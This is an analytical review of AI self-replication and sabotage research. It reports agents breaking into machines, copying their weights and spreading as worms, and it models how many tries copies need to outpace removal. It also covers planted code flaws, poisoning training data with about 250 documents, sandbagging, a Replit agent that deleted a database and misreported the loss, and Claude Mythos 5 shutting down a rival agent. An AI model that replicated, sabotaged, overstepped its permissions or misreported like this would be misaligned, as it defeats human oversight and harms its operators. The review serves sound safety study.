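An agent that averages roughly 60% across the eleven evaluations might succeed at each one 60% of the time, in which case it would complete a chain of all eleven about 0.4% of the time. It might instead always succeed at seven and always fail the other four, in which case it would never complete the chain. The 2025 results partly fit the second pattern, since the five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but much worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. A companion article, the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*,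 cautioned that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate.

The institute does not appear to have published RepliBench scores for any model released in 2026, so the 60% figure is more than a year old. AI companies now have less reason to publish such scores. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy no longer lists autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger its stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

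### Copying onto a machine the agent can already use

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the chain in one run but removed its hardest early obstacle by giving each agent working credentials for a second machine with a suitable processor. The agent was told to replicate itself there. It had to log in, copy its weights and harness, install some missing software, and start both the model and the harness. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran on its own and answered a greeting.

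Of the 32 models tested, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times each. One of those two, Qwen2.5-32B, has 32 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family succeeded three times. Ten trials are too few for precise estimates. Seven successes are consistent with a true rate from 35% to 93%, and a model that never succeeded could still have a true rate of 26%.

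OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested stronger models on similar tasks and concluded that the risk was minimal. Pan and colleagues thought those tests had failed to bring out the models' full ability. Before each action, Pan and colleagues' harness made the model write down what it still lacked, what it had learned and its next three steps. The companies had not described their harnesses in enough detail for anyone to repeat the comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the harness and how much from the tasks.

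Two other studies gave agents access to a cluster of machines and asked them to keep a busy service running, to see whether they would copy themselves without being told to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), one agent raised the number of its copies from one to three. Another copied itself successfully but in the wrong way, so it failed the job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that some highly capable models stayed within their limits while others of similar ability made far too many copies. These results show more about whether agents will copy themselves than whether they can, because the cluster already had software for starting copies, so the agents didn't have to find a machine or install a model from scratch.

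### Where Palisade's agents stopped

In the experiment by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, the agent had to break into the second machine before it could install anything there. The researchers recorded eight milestones. The first four covered the intrusion: finding the web application on the target, getting login credentials, logging in, and gaining full control of the machine. The last four covered the deployment: finding the model files, copying the weights to the target, starting the software that runs the model, and getting an answer from the copy.

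The target was easy to break into and easy to use afterwards. The prompt named the target, so the agent didn't have to search for one, and the machine had the processors and disk space the model needed. Once an agent had exploited the target's one weakness, it could read a username and password that gave access to the whole machine. Real web applications rarely expose credentials this way, so an intruder would usually need further steps.

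Leaving out refusals raises the success rate most for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs. It produced a working copy in 33% of the runs in which it cooperated, but in only 15% of all runs. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 runs, so counting refusals lowers its rate only from 81% to about 73%.

The table shows where runs ended. The "control" column gives the share of cooperative runs that completed the whole intrusion. Each later stage has a *transition rate*, the share of runs completing the previous stage that also completed this one. Only the Qwen agents had to hand over to a second agent after the intrusion.

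| Model (cooperative runs) | Control | Handoff | Files found | Weights copied | Model started | Copy answered | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (36) | 100% | – | 97% | 23% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (37) | 100% | – | 100% | 86% | 81% | 23% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (36) | 97% | – | 100% | 100% | 97% | 85% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (47) | 96% | – | 93% | 48% | 0% | – | 0% |
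| GPT-5.1 (85) | 91% | – | 100% | 28% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (36) | 94% | – | 100% | 85% | 41% | 100% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (47) | 64% | 50% | 80% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (48) | 58% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 100% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (31) | 81% | 40% | 70% | 57% | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (25) | 36% | – | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |

(GPT-5.1 found the files in one more run than it gained control, because they were on its starting machine. The table rounds this down to 100%.)

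The success rate rose from 6% with Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% in seven months. With 36 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals for the two Claude models are roughly 2–18% and 65–90%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4 had already gained control of the target in every run, so all of the improvement came in what the models did after the break-in.

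### How much one repair would help

Multiplying the transition rates gives the success rate for the whole task. For Opus 4, this is 1.00 × 0.97 × 0.23 × 0.50 × 0.50, or about 6%. The multiplication is valid even if the stages aren't independent, because each rate covers only the runs that reached that stage.

Opus 4 did worst at copying the weights, where it succeeded 23% of the time. If it had always succeeded at that stage and nothing else had changed, it would have completed the whole task about 24% of the time, four times its actual rate. Most runs would still have failed, because two other stages would each have stopped half of the remaining runs. Eliminating failures at just one of those two stages instead would have raised the completion rate to only 11%.

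The estimate of 24% assumes that the rescued runs would have done as well in the later stages as the eight that got there. Opus 4.5's results show why this is uncertain. It copied the weights 86% of the time and started the model 81% of the time, largely fixing two of its predecessor's weak stages. But its copies answered only 23% of the time, so it completed 16% of its runs. If they had answered half the time, as Opus 4's did, it would have completed 35%. The last stage may not have become any harder. Only four of Opus 4's runs had reached it, and two successes in four are too few to estimate the true rate well, so the stage may have looked more reliable than it was.

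Other models had one weak stage and would have gained far more from a single repair. Opus 4.5 would have gone from 16% to 70% if its copies had always answered, and GPT-5.4 from 33% to 81% if it had always been able to start the model. Judged by overall rates alone, Opus 4.5 looks close to Opus 4, although one repair would have made it succeed most of the time.

Qwen3.5-122B is harder to classify. Half of its runs that gained control ended at the handoff, when the first agent should have started a second one to do the installation. The researchers had added the second agent because a single agent's record of the intrusion took up too much of the *context window*, the limited amount of text that a model can consider at once. The handoff is a feature of this harness, and replication does not require it. If the handoff had always worked, the model's success rate would have doubled to 38%.

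### Deployment failed more often than intrusion

The six Claude and GPT models failed in 228 of their 277 cooperative runs. In 215 of those failures, or 94%, the agent had already taken control of the target. Of the Qwen models' 122 failures, 59 came before the agent had control and 63 came after. The two weakest models at intrusion were Qwen3.5-35B, which found the credentials in 40% of its runs, and Qwen3.6-27B, which found them in 58%.

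The near-perfect intrusion rates depend heavily on the target. On a well-defended machine, the same agents would presumably fail to break in more often, and their skill at deployment would matter less. The experiment does show that an agent that has taken over a machine with suitable hardware may still be unable to get a model running on it, as GPT-5 was every time.

Deployment rates also depend on how much of the work somebody has done in advance. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 30% of the runs where it gained control, and Qwen3.6-27B in 57%. Both rates are lower than the 70% that Pan and colleagues reported for the older Qwen2.5-32B. Their agent could find a ready-made script for starting the model among its own files, whereas Palisade's agents had to install the serving software and choose their own settings.

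Agents' weakness at installing and running models is unlikely to offer lasting protection, because this is ordinary engineering work that AI companies want their agents to do well. The weakness remains at larger scale, where writing code for serving models was one of the weakest areas for OpenAI's agents in October 2026. But running an existing model with standard software is easier, and Opus 4.6 already did it reliably.

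Air and colleagues attributed most of the failures after the handoff to full context windows and to file transfers that ran out of time. A different harness or a longer time limit could fix both. Some agents realised, without anyone suggesting it, that the model was publicly available and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying roughly 119 gigabytes from the first machine. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

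An agent that fails during deployment also keeps its control of the machine, at least if nobody is watching. If a fresh agent could take over after each failure, with up to five independent tries at each stage, Opus 4's rates would give it about a 68% chance of getting a working copy, compared with 6% in a single run. The tries would not be fully independent, because each agent might fill its context window in the same way. But a new agent begins with an empty window and could start from its predecessor's notes.

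In October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether small models could spread between cheap household devices. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study, a model with nine billion parameters managed to set itself up on unfamiliar hardware 45% of the time at first, and between 61% and 84% of the time when each generation passed notes to the next. The notes helped even though the weights did not change, so a success rate measured on a fresh agent can understate what a series of agents could do.

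### Finding a machine that can run the model

Palisade's agents needed a target with powerful graphics processors, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues thought the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory was probably finding such a server that was also reachable and weak enough to break into, but they didn't test this.

Anthropic's experiment tested whether a model could run on much worse hardware. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the researchers connected 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a thousand-token response would take about 43 minutes. A nine-billion-parameter model could prepare itself to run on eight of nine classes of hardware. According to Centrum.cz, setup took 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model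 and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes for a whole replication.

The small models had the same difficulty as the models in RepliBench. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. A larger model, GLM-5.2, completed it, and was the only open-weight model in the study to do so, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. In four of five trials, GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices on a test network.

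Four successes in five trials are consistent with a true success rate from 28% to 99%. The researchers called the result an upper bound because they simulated the eight devices in software and left each with a way in that required no password. Saxton quotes their conclusion that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", but the researchers expected small models to reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate.

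### Tasks missing from the end-to-end tests

Each experiment left out part of the chain. The table compares evidence from separate tests with evidence from runs in which an agent had to produce a working copy.

| Task | Tested separately | Tested as part of a whole replication |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Some success at persuading simulated people to give it | No |
| Passing identity checks | Every model failed in 2025 | No |
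| Renting a machine | Models did well on simulated providers | Only with credentials supplied |
| Finding a machine to break into | Not in RepliBench | Only on a small simulated network |
| Breaking in | Yes, including on AISI's much harder ranges | Only on easy, undefended targets |
| Installing and starting the model | Weak in 2025 | Yes, up to 81% with the break-in included |
| Keeping the copy running for weeks | Weak in 2025 | No |

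The result for identity checks may already be out of date. Better image generators came out soon after the AI Security Institute's tests, and the institute had expected scores to improve substantially once models could use them. However, *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian report published by Albeu after the attack on Hugging Face, still lists paying for servers, confirming an identity and keeping access to machines among the main obstacles outside the laboratory.

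These gaps make it impossible to turn Palisade's 81% into an estimate for the real world. Suppose an agent had to do everything in Palisade's test and also find a suitable machine, get past real defences and keep its copy running for a month. If it succeeded at each of the three extra tasks half the time, its overall success rate would fall from 81% to 10%. If it succeeded at each 10% of the time, the overall rate would be less than one in a thousand. Nobody has measured those three rates in a single run, and they would affect the overall rate far more than any further improvement in deployment.

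An agent may not need to do every task in the table, though. One that breaks into machines doesn't have to pay rent or prove its identity, so its failures at money and identity checks protect only against replication on rented machines. An agent inside an AI company could skip even more of the tasks. Albeu quotes Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought unauthorised copying might be more likely in a place already built to run powerful models. Such a place already has the processors, the serving software and often the weights, so the agent would mainly have to start a copy without permission and keep people from noticing it.

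## How reliable each copy must be for replication to continue

Anyone who finds a single unauthorised copy can switch off the machine it runs on. Replication is much harder to stop when agents make new copies faster than people remove old ones, which can happen even if most copying attempts fail. The reliability an agent needs therefore depends on how many attempts each copy gets.

### Breaking even

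The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of working copies that one copy makes before somebody shuts it down. If each copy gets n tries and each try succeeds with probability p, then R = np. The population tends to grow if R is above 1 and shrink if R is below 1. An agent with a 6% success rate needs about 17 tries per copy for R to be at least 1 (17 × 0.06 = 1.02). An agent with an 81% success rate needs two tries, and one with a 1% success rate needs 100.

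The longer a copy survives, the more tries it gets. Each replication in the Palisade experiment took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compared this speed with the median of 10 days that companies took to detect an intrusion, a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant. At one try an hour, a copy could make 240 tries in ten days, so it would need to succeed only 0.4% of the time to replace itself on average. Defenders would have to remove each copy within about 16 hours on average to push R below 1 for an agent that succeeds 6% of the time. But a copy could make 240 tries only if it could find that many machines worth trying.

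### Why a growing population can still die out

An R above 1 doesn't guarantee survival, because the first copy may fail at every try. Mathematicians study this risk with a *branching process*, a model in which each individual in every generation has a random number of offspring. Francis Galton and Henry Watson developed it in the 1870s to work out how often family names disappear.

Each copy's line eventually dies out with some probability q. If the copy makes k new copies, all of their lines must die out too, which happens with probability qᵏ. Averaging over every possible k gives an equation for q. When a copy makes many independent tries that each have a small chance of success, its number of offspring roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, and the equation becomes q = e^(−R(1 − q)). The extinction probability is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. If R is 1 or less, the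 only solution in that range is 1, so the line is certain to die out. If R is 1.5, q is about 0.42.

The table applies this to an agent with a 6% success rate.

| Tries per copy | R | Chance that one copy's line dies out | Chance that all of five independent lines die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 17 | 1.02 | 96% | 82% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 69% | 15% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 42% | 1% |
| 50 | 3 | 6% | Less than one in a million |

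An agent that barely breaks even will almost always die out, but a modest increase in the number of tries changes that, especially if several copies start at once. Most of the risk to a line comes at the beginning. With an R of 1.5, the first copy has a 22% chance of making no copies, which accounts for about half of all extinctions. Once ten copies are running, the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in 6,000. A population that is certain to die out can still grow for a while first. With an R of 0.9, one copy's line contains ten copies on average, counting the first.

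These figures assume that copies succeed and fail independently, that each gets about the same number of tries, that later copies are as capable as the first, and that targets never run out. If five copies ran on machines rented through one account, the rental company could remove all five by closing it, and the chance of extinction might be closer to 42% than 1%. Uneven lifetimes also raise the chance of extinction. If every copy faces a constant chance of shutdown, many disappear early while a few last a long time, and the extinction probability becomes 1/R. That is 67% for an R of 1.5, even though copies make just as many new copies on average.

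Targets eventually run out. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) gives the classical model of a *worm*, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. If i is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, that share grows at a rate proportional to i(1 − i). Growth is almost exponential at first, then slows as more of the worm's attempts reach machines it has already infected. The model doesn't include machines being cleaned. If owners clean their machines but leave them vulnerable, a worm that starts with an R of 1.5 levels off once it occupies a third of the vulnerable machines, because a third of its attempts then reach machines that are already infected, which lowers R to 1.

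### Palisade's chain of copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could copy itself. After an agent running Qwen3.5-122B had copied itself to a new machine, they saved that machine's state. They then started new runs from the saved state, with the copy attacking a second target, and repeated the process for a third. They call each step a hop.

| Hop | Runs without a refusal | Gained control of the target | Produced a working copy |
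|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47 of 124 | 64% | 19% |
| Second | 114 of 114 | 94% | 9% |
| Third | 94 of 421 | 96% | 6% |

With one try at each hop, an agent would complete all three about 0.1% of the time (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). With twenty independent tries at each, it would do so about 59% of the time, even if only one copy from each hop attempted the next. If every copy attempted the next hop with twenty tries of its own, the three hops would have R values of 3.8, 1.8 and 1.2, and the chance of at least one copy in the third generation would be about 95%.

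The percentages in the last two columns leave out refusals. If refusals count as failures, the third hop succeeded in only 6 of 421 runs, or 1.4%. Twenty tries would then give an R of about 0.3, and the population would shrink. But Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent, and anyone with an open-weight model can remove its safety training. The third-hop rate without refusals is also imprecise, because six successes in 94 runs are consistent with a true rate of roughly 3% to 13%. The break-even point could therefore be anywhere from 8 tries to more than 30.

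Success rates may have fallen because each hop had a different target, not because the copies deteriorated, since every copy had the same weights. The later copies were better than the first agent at taking control of their targets, but worse at installing the model there. At the third hop, only 29 of the 90 runs that gained control started the second agent, which was meant to install the model. Runs that began from the same saved machine also inherited any quirks in how the previous agent had set it up, so twenty tries from one machine might not be independent.

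The researchers ran one chain without saved states. They gave a single instruction to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to Finland, and the next reached India, exploiting a different weakness each time. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. If the model's 33% success rate on the first target applied to all three, it would complete such a chain about 4% of the time. The run showed that an unbroken chain is possible, but nobody has measured how often one would succeed.

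For a population to continue, each copy has to start attacking other machines, not just answer a test question. In most runs, the researchers' software launched the next attack. When the agent had to launch it, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs (6%), compared with 19% in the standard test. The 6% figure is more relevant for estimating R, but it is based on only two successes.

### A worm that spread despite its failures

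In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released a worm into an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, workstations and household devices. The worm was driven by an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and reached a fifth generation of copies.

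The agent's individual attempts were much less reliable. It exploited a weakness in 44% of attempts. Once it controlled a machine, it installed a working copy 88% of the time, partly because the researchers had given it special tools for installation. Multiplying the two rates gives 39%. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 467*, calculated about 37% for a full attack by including the roughly 80% chance of finding the weakness and using an exploitation rate of about 53%. The 53% rate counts every machine equally, while the 44% rate is lower because the agent made more attempts on difficult machines.

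At a 39% success rate, a copy would need three attempts to produce at least one new copy on average. The worm's copies could make far more attempts than that, because nobody was removing them and different copies could attack a machine that had resisted earlier attempts. One machine had a flaw that became public only after the model's training, and the worm gained control of it in 13 of 27 attempts, or 48%. If each success came in a different run, the worm gained control of that machine in 13 of the 15 runs.

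Retries were also useful because another copy might well avoid the mistake that made the first one fail. In about two-thirds of failed exploitation attempts, the agent had found the weakness and chosen a suitable approach but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as a syntax error. Copies also shared passwords and told new copies which targets remained. Copies on machines without graphics processors used machines that had them for reasoning, and could switch to another if one became unavailable.

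The attempts were not fully independent. A password found on one machine made later attacks easier, but a failed attack sometimes left a service unresponsive for the next copy. Some machines were also much harder to infect than others. If every attempt on every machine had a 39% chance of success, five attempts on each would have infected 91% of the network.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network. It spread roughly linearly at first and then slowed, whereas a population with a constant R would grow exponentially. A likely reason is that the copies didn't gain computing power as they spread. All 15 runs shared 30 graphics processors, which allowed each run about ten requests to the model at a time, however many copies it had.

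Guan and colleagues designed the network to test the agent's reasoning, and real networks would be less favourable to it. Every machine had at least one weakness and could be reached from every other machine. The network had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection system. Nobody tried to remove the copies, so the experiment measured how far they could spread, not whether they could replace themselves faster than a security team could shut them down.

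A real worm would also face a shortage of graphics processors, which the shared processors hid. Only 5 of the 33 machines, or 15%, represented machines with graphics processors, and the worm didn't have to run its own model on them. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent full access to machines with real graphics processors. It installed the model and launched a copy that used it in 69% of 32 attempts, compared with 94% when the copy could use the shared processors.

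The share of machines with suitable processors could easily make the difference between growth and decline. Suppose each copy gets 100 tries and can't tell in advance which machines are suitable. At the measured rates, about 30% of tries at suitable machines would produce a copy that runs its own model (0.44 × 0.69). If 15% of machines were suitable, as on this network, each copy would make about 4.6 such copies. If only 1% were suitable, each would make about 0.3, and the whole worm would eventually stop as it ran out of machines that could run the model.

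On the other hand, a defender can't count on stopping this kind of worm by fixing one flaw. A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so its R falls to zero once owners patch the flaws it uses. Guan and colleagues' worm worked out an attack for each machine. It could also use newly published information, and it succeeded in 61% of attempts on three machines whose flaws were disclosed after the model was trained. Patching any one flaw would lower its R, but perhaps not below 1.

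### Money, hardware and shutdown

An agent that rents its machines must earn more than its own rent before it can support a copy. Air and colleagues put the cost of suitable hardware at $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller Qwen models and $5 to $8 for Qwen3.5-122B. An agent that earned $1.50 an hour on a $1.50 machine could keep running indefinitely but couldn't pay for a copy. One that earned $3 could also pay for a copy, but the two might compete for the same work. Agents also have to keep their software and accounts working, which leaves less time for earning money or making copies.

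An agent that breaks into machines pays no rent but needs hardware that can run it. Household devices outnumber servers with graphics processors and are often less secure. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported Anthropic's experiments with such devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They expected that a replicator running on household devices might take days to double its numbers, but would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point of control.

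Anthropic's tests didn't produce a population that could sustain itself, because the model that completed the copying sequence made no copies of itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that this model, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each simulated device. A self-sustaining population would need a model small enough to run on the devices and capable enough to repeat the process.

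If such a model appeared, its survival would depend on how fast people cleaned up infected devices. Internet providers have done this before with botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices. According to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, quarantining homes infected by the Mirai botnet cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified customers. At constant rates, that means removing about 17% of the remaining infections each day with quarantine and 9% without notification.

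A replicator that would double every three days without cleanup could outgrow either rate of removal. One that would double every five days would have an R of about 1.4 under the slower cleanup and 0.8 under the faster one, so notifying customers could be enough to turn growth into decline. Zhou and Freeman's estimate of "days" is too rough to show which case would apply. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that they based it on one type of device and one earlier botnet, Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices at its peak.

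### Whether replicating agents would stay marginal

According to Air and colleagues, METR's 2024 analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that a rogue AI may soon be impossible to stop because it could spread copies of itself across thousands of computers.

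Others expect practical limits to keep these agents marginal. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the security expert Watkins argued that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too much hardware to replicate itself. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor quoted by AFP, said that people using AI to hack are currently a bigger threat than AI acting on its own.

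Much of this disagreement depends on how well companies and governments could control computing power. A large population of agents would need a lot of hardware, which would make it easier to notice. Providers can also probably block suspicious payments more easily than police can prevent online theft. But graphics processors are spread across many countries, and the agents would need only some providers that do little to check their customers. If the population split into separate groups with their own accounts and machines, investigators who found one group might not find the others.

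A population of copies can also survive without becoming powerful. In the simple model with cleanup, a population that starts with an R of 1.1 would settle at about 9% of the vulnerable machines. It might be very hard to eliminate but still have far less computing power than the companies and governments opposing it. A commenter in a discussion of *personality self replicators*, agents that run on other companies' models and don't copy weights, predicts that such agents would quickly fill any niche able to support a few of them. If so, once R passes 1, the size of the niche would matter more than further gains in reliability.

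So far, replication has been slower to arrive than some people expected. In May 2025, Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* imagined about 100,000 rogue agents operating by November 2026, 70% of them devoted to earning money. Zhou and Freeman wrote in October 2026 that no full rogue replicator existed yet. This may be partly because models seldom try to replicate. Air and colleagues note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the models' measured ability rose. That limit would not apply if a person deliberately released a worm.

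### Why companies no longer use replication as a threshold

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI still uses autonomous replication as a threshold. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of protections. In 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not require those protections, and in 2026 it removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether. OpenAI dropped it as a threshold in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

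Air and colleagues don't give the companies' reasons, but at least two are plausible. R depends on the number of tries, the supply of targets and the speed of removal as well as on the model, so no score on a replication test can mark the point at which a population would sustain itself. And since people can already build worms with open-weight models, a company may see little benefit in holding back a closed model because of replication.

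The second reason is weaker for a model much more capable than anything people can download. Such a model might find machines, money and ways to survive that existing worms could not, and its developer couldn't recall the copies once they had spread.

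## Sabotage: from one destructive act to steady underperformance

An agent can sabotage its employer without finding new machines or installing itself on them. How reliable it has to be depends on the damage it is trying to do. It might destroy something, plant a flaw, tamper with the data that trains another model, or do poor work for months.

| Form | What the agent has to get right | What one failure costs it | Can people repair the damage? |
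|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive act | One step, such as deleting a database | Little, if it can try again | Yes, if they have a backup the agent couldn't reach |
| Planted flaw | One flaw has to pass review and then go unnoticed | Possibly everything, if reviewers start looking for other flaws | Usually, if they find it before anyone uses it |
| Tampered training data | Enough bad examples have to reach the model, perhaps a few hundred | Little, unless an example makes somebody suspicious | Yes, by retraining the model, if they trace the problem to the data |
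| Steady underperformance | Poor work on a large share of chosen tasks, without standing out | Almost nothing | They can redo the work but can't get the time back |

### Destructive acts

Accidents with coding agents show how little skill a destructive act takes. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who was using the agent to build an app. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then wrongly told him that the deletion couldn't be undone, but he recovered the data by restoring an earlier version of the database. Later that year, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that it had erased a whole drive when asked to clear one project's temporary files. The deletion bypassed the recycle bin, so the user couldn't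 simply restore the files.

Neither agent was trying to cause harm. An agent that was trying to, with the same permissions, would presumably succeed almost every time. The harm depends mostly on what the agent has permission to delete and whether anyone has a copy.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of its attempts to delete a database, and the owner can restore 99% of deleted databases from a backup. The chance that an attempt causes permanent loss is then about 1%. If the agent's permissions also cover the backups, and it deletes those just as reliably, the chance rises to about 90%. A backup restores only the data that existed when it was made, and it helps only if the owner notices the damage before the clean copies expire. People notice a missing database almost at once. If an agent altered a few figures each day instead, every copy the owner kept might contain errors by the time anyone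 noticed.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 lists accidental file deletions among the model's occasional mistakes in testing. As with Opus 4, Anthropic took such mistakes as a sign that the model was too unreliable to carry out long, secret plans, but accidental deletions can do damage without any plan.

Models have also taken destructive action on purpose, at least in experiments. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) describes an experiment in which several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Claude Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival agent.

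### Planted flaws

Planting a flaw also takes only one success, but the flaw must then go unnoticed for as long as it matters. If reviewers have the same chance of finding it each month, that chance must be 5.6% or less for the flaw to have at least an even chance of lasting a year, and 2.8% or less for two years. The agent usually can't do much to protect the flaw once it is in place, so these odds depend on how well the agent hid it and how hard people look.

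Anthropic thought that a useful backdoor would be difficult to write. It would have to make the company's systems much easier to break into than they already are, and it would have to be hard for people to find but easy for a later model. A later model far more capable than any person might find a very well hidden backdoor, but it would gain little from it because it could probably break in anyway. Anthropic therefore expected the agent to need careful strategy, many attempts or both.

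An agent that tries to plant 20 flaws, each with a 10% chance of getting past review, has an 88% chance of planting at least one. But reviewers would stop 18 of the 20 on average. Anthropic argued that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough to prevent a catastrophe, because staff would then search for the rest. They would only start that search if someone recognised at least one of the caught flaws as more than an ordinary bug.

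People at Anthropic review changes to the company's shared code, and a Claude model also checks them but can't block them. Code for early-stage research doesn't always go through this process, so an agent might find it easier to rig an experiment than to weaken a security system. The agent would still have to pick an experiment that mattered and change the result without making the result look odd. Anthropic expected its monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results, where there may be no faulty line of code to find.

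A model could also leave a serious flaw without intending sabotage. In April 2026, Anthropic thought it possible, though unlikely, that Claude Mythos Preview would work around a security restriction in a way that left a permanent weakness. Such a flaw would probably be easier to find than a deliberate one, because the model was usually open about what it had done. It was dishonest about such actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of its responses.

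Deliberate cases of sabotage have so far come from artificial settings. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, leading models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. An agent can do damage through data, such as mislabelled transcripts, as well as through code.

### Tampered training data

An agent that wants to corrupt a later model through its training data needs more than one success, but possibly not many more. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A hundred documents did not work reliably. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

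The largest model in the experiment trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet about the same number of bad documents worked on both. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. This was surprising because many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would become harder as models grew.

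If 250 is the right number, the agent doesn't need a high success rate for each document. It would need to write about 280 if 90% got past the filters, and about 2,500 if only 10% did. Writing 2,500 documents is not much work for a language model, but the 2,250 rejected ones would be a fairly conspicuous warning. An agent that wrote the program for generating a dataset might insert all 250 in a single act, but the filters would then catch either all of them or none.

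The experiment used models far smaller than today's leading ones and taught them a simple behaviour, producing gibberish. 250 documents might not be enough to teach a model something more complex, such as writing insecure code for certain users, and the effect might not survive later safety training. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so they didn't test whether an agent could do so unnoticed.

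In February, Anthropic was more sceptical about poisoned data too subtle for anyone to detect, and thought that a large amount of it would struggle to compete with ordinary training on clean data. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that Anthropic hadn't explained its reasoning and that the claim wasn't obviously true. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised its report in March. The October result suggests that clean data can't always dilute a backdoor, presumably because the trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean data. But the documents in that experiment were conspicuous, so the result doesn't settle whether clean data would dilute subtle poisoned data.

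In February, Anthropic called its data review a moderate safeguard, but by April it rated data review and monitoring combined as weak. According to Anthropic, giving a successor harmful goals in general would require many examples, each too subtle to reveal the plan. It would be much easier to create data that made the successor misbehave only in particular circumstances, such as by making a future monitoring model overlook something. But the agent would still have to write the code that produced this data without alerting the current monitor.

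### Steady underperformance

A sandbagging agent can slow work down by writing buggy code, pursuing unpromising ideas or taking too long, but it has to do so across a large share of that work.

Even in February, when people still took part in all critical research, Anthropic thought that sandbagging might make a particular experiment or safeguard take up to four times as long. If a project consisted of tasks of equal length and an agent quadrupled the time for 90% of them, the project would take 3.7 times as long. Halving the agent's consistency halves the delay, so if it slowed only 45% of tasks, the project would take about 2.4 times as long. At 5%, it would take only 1.15 times as long.

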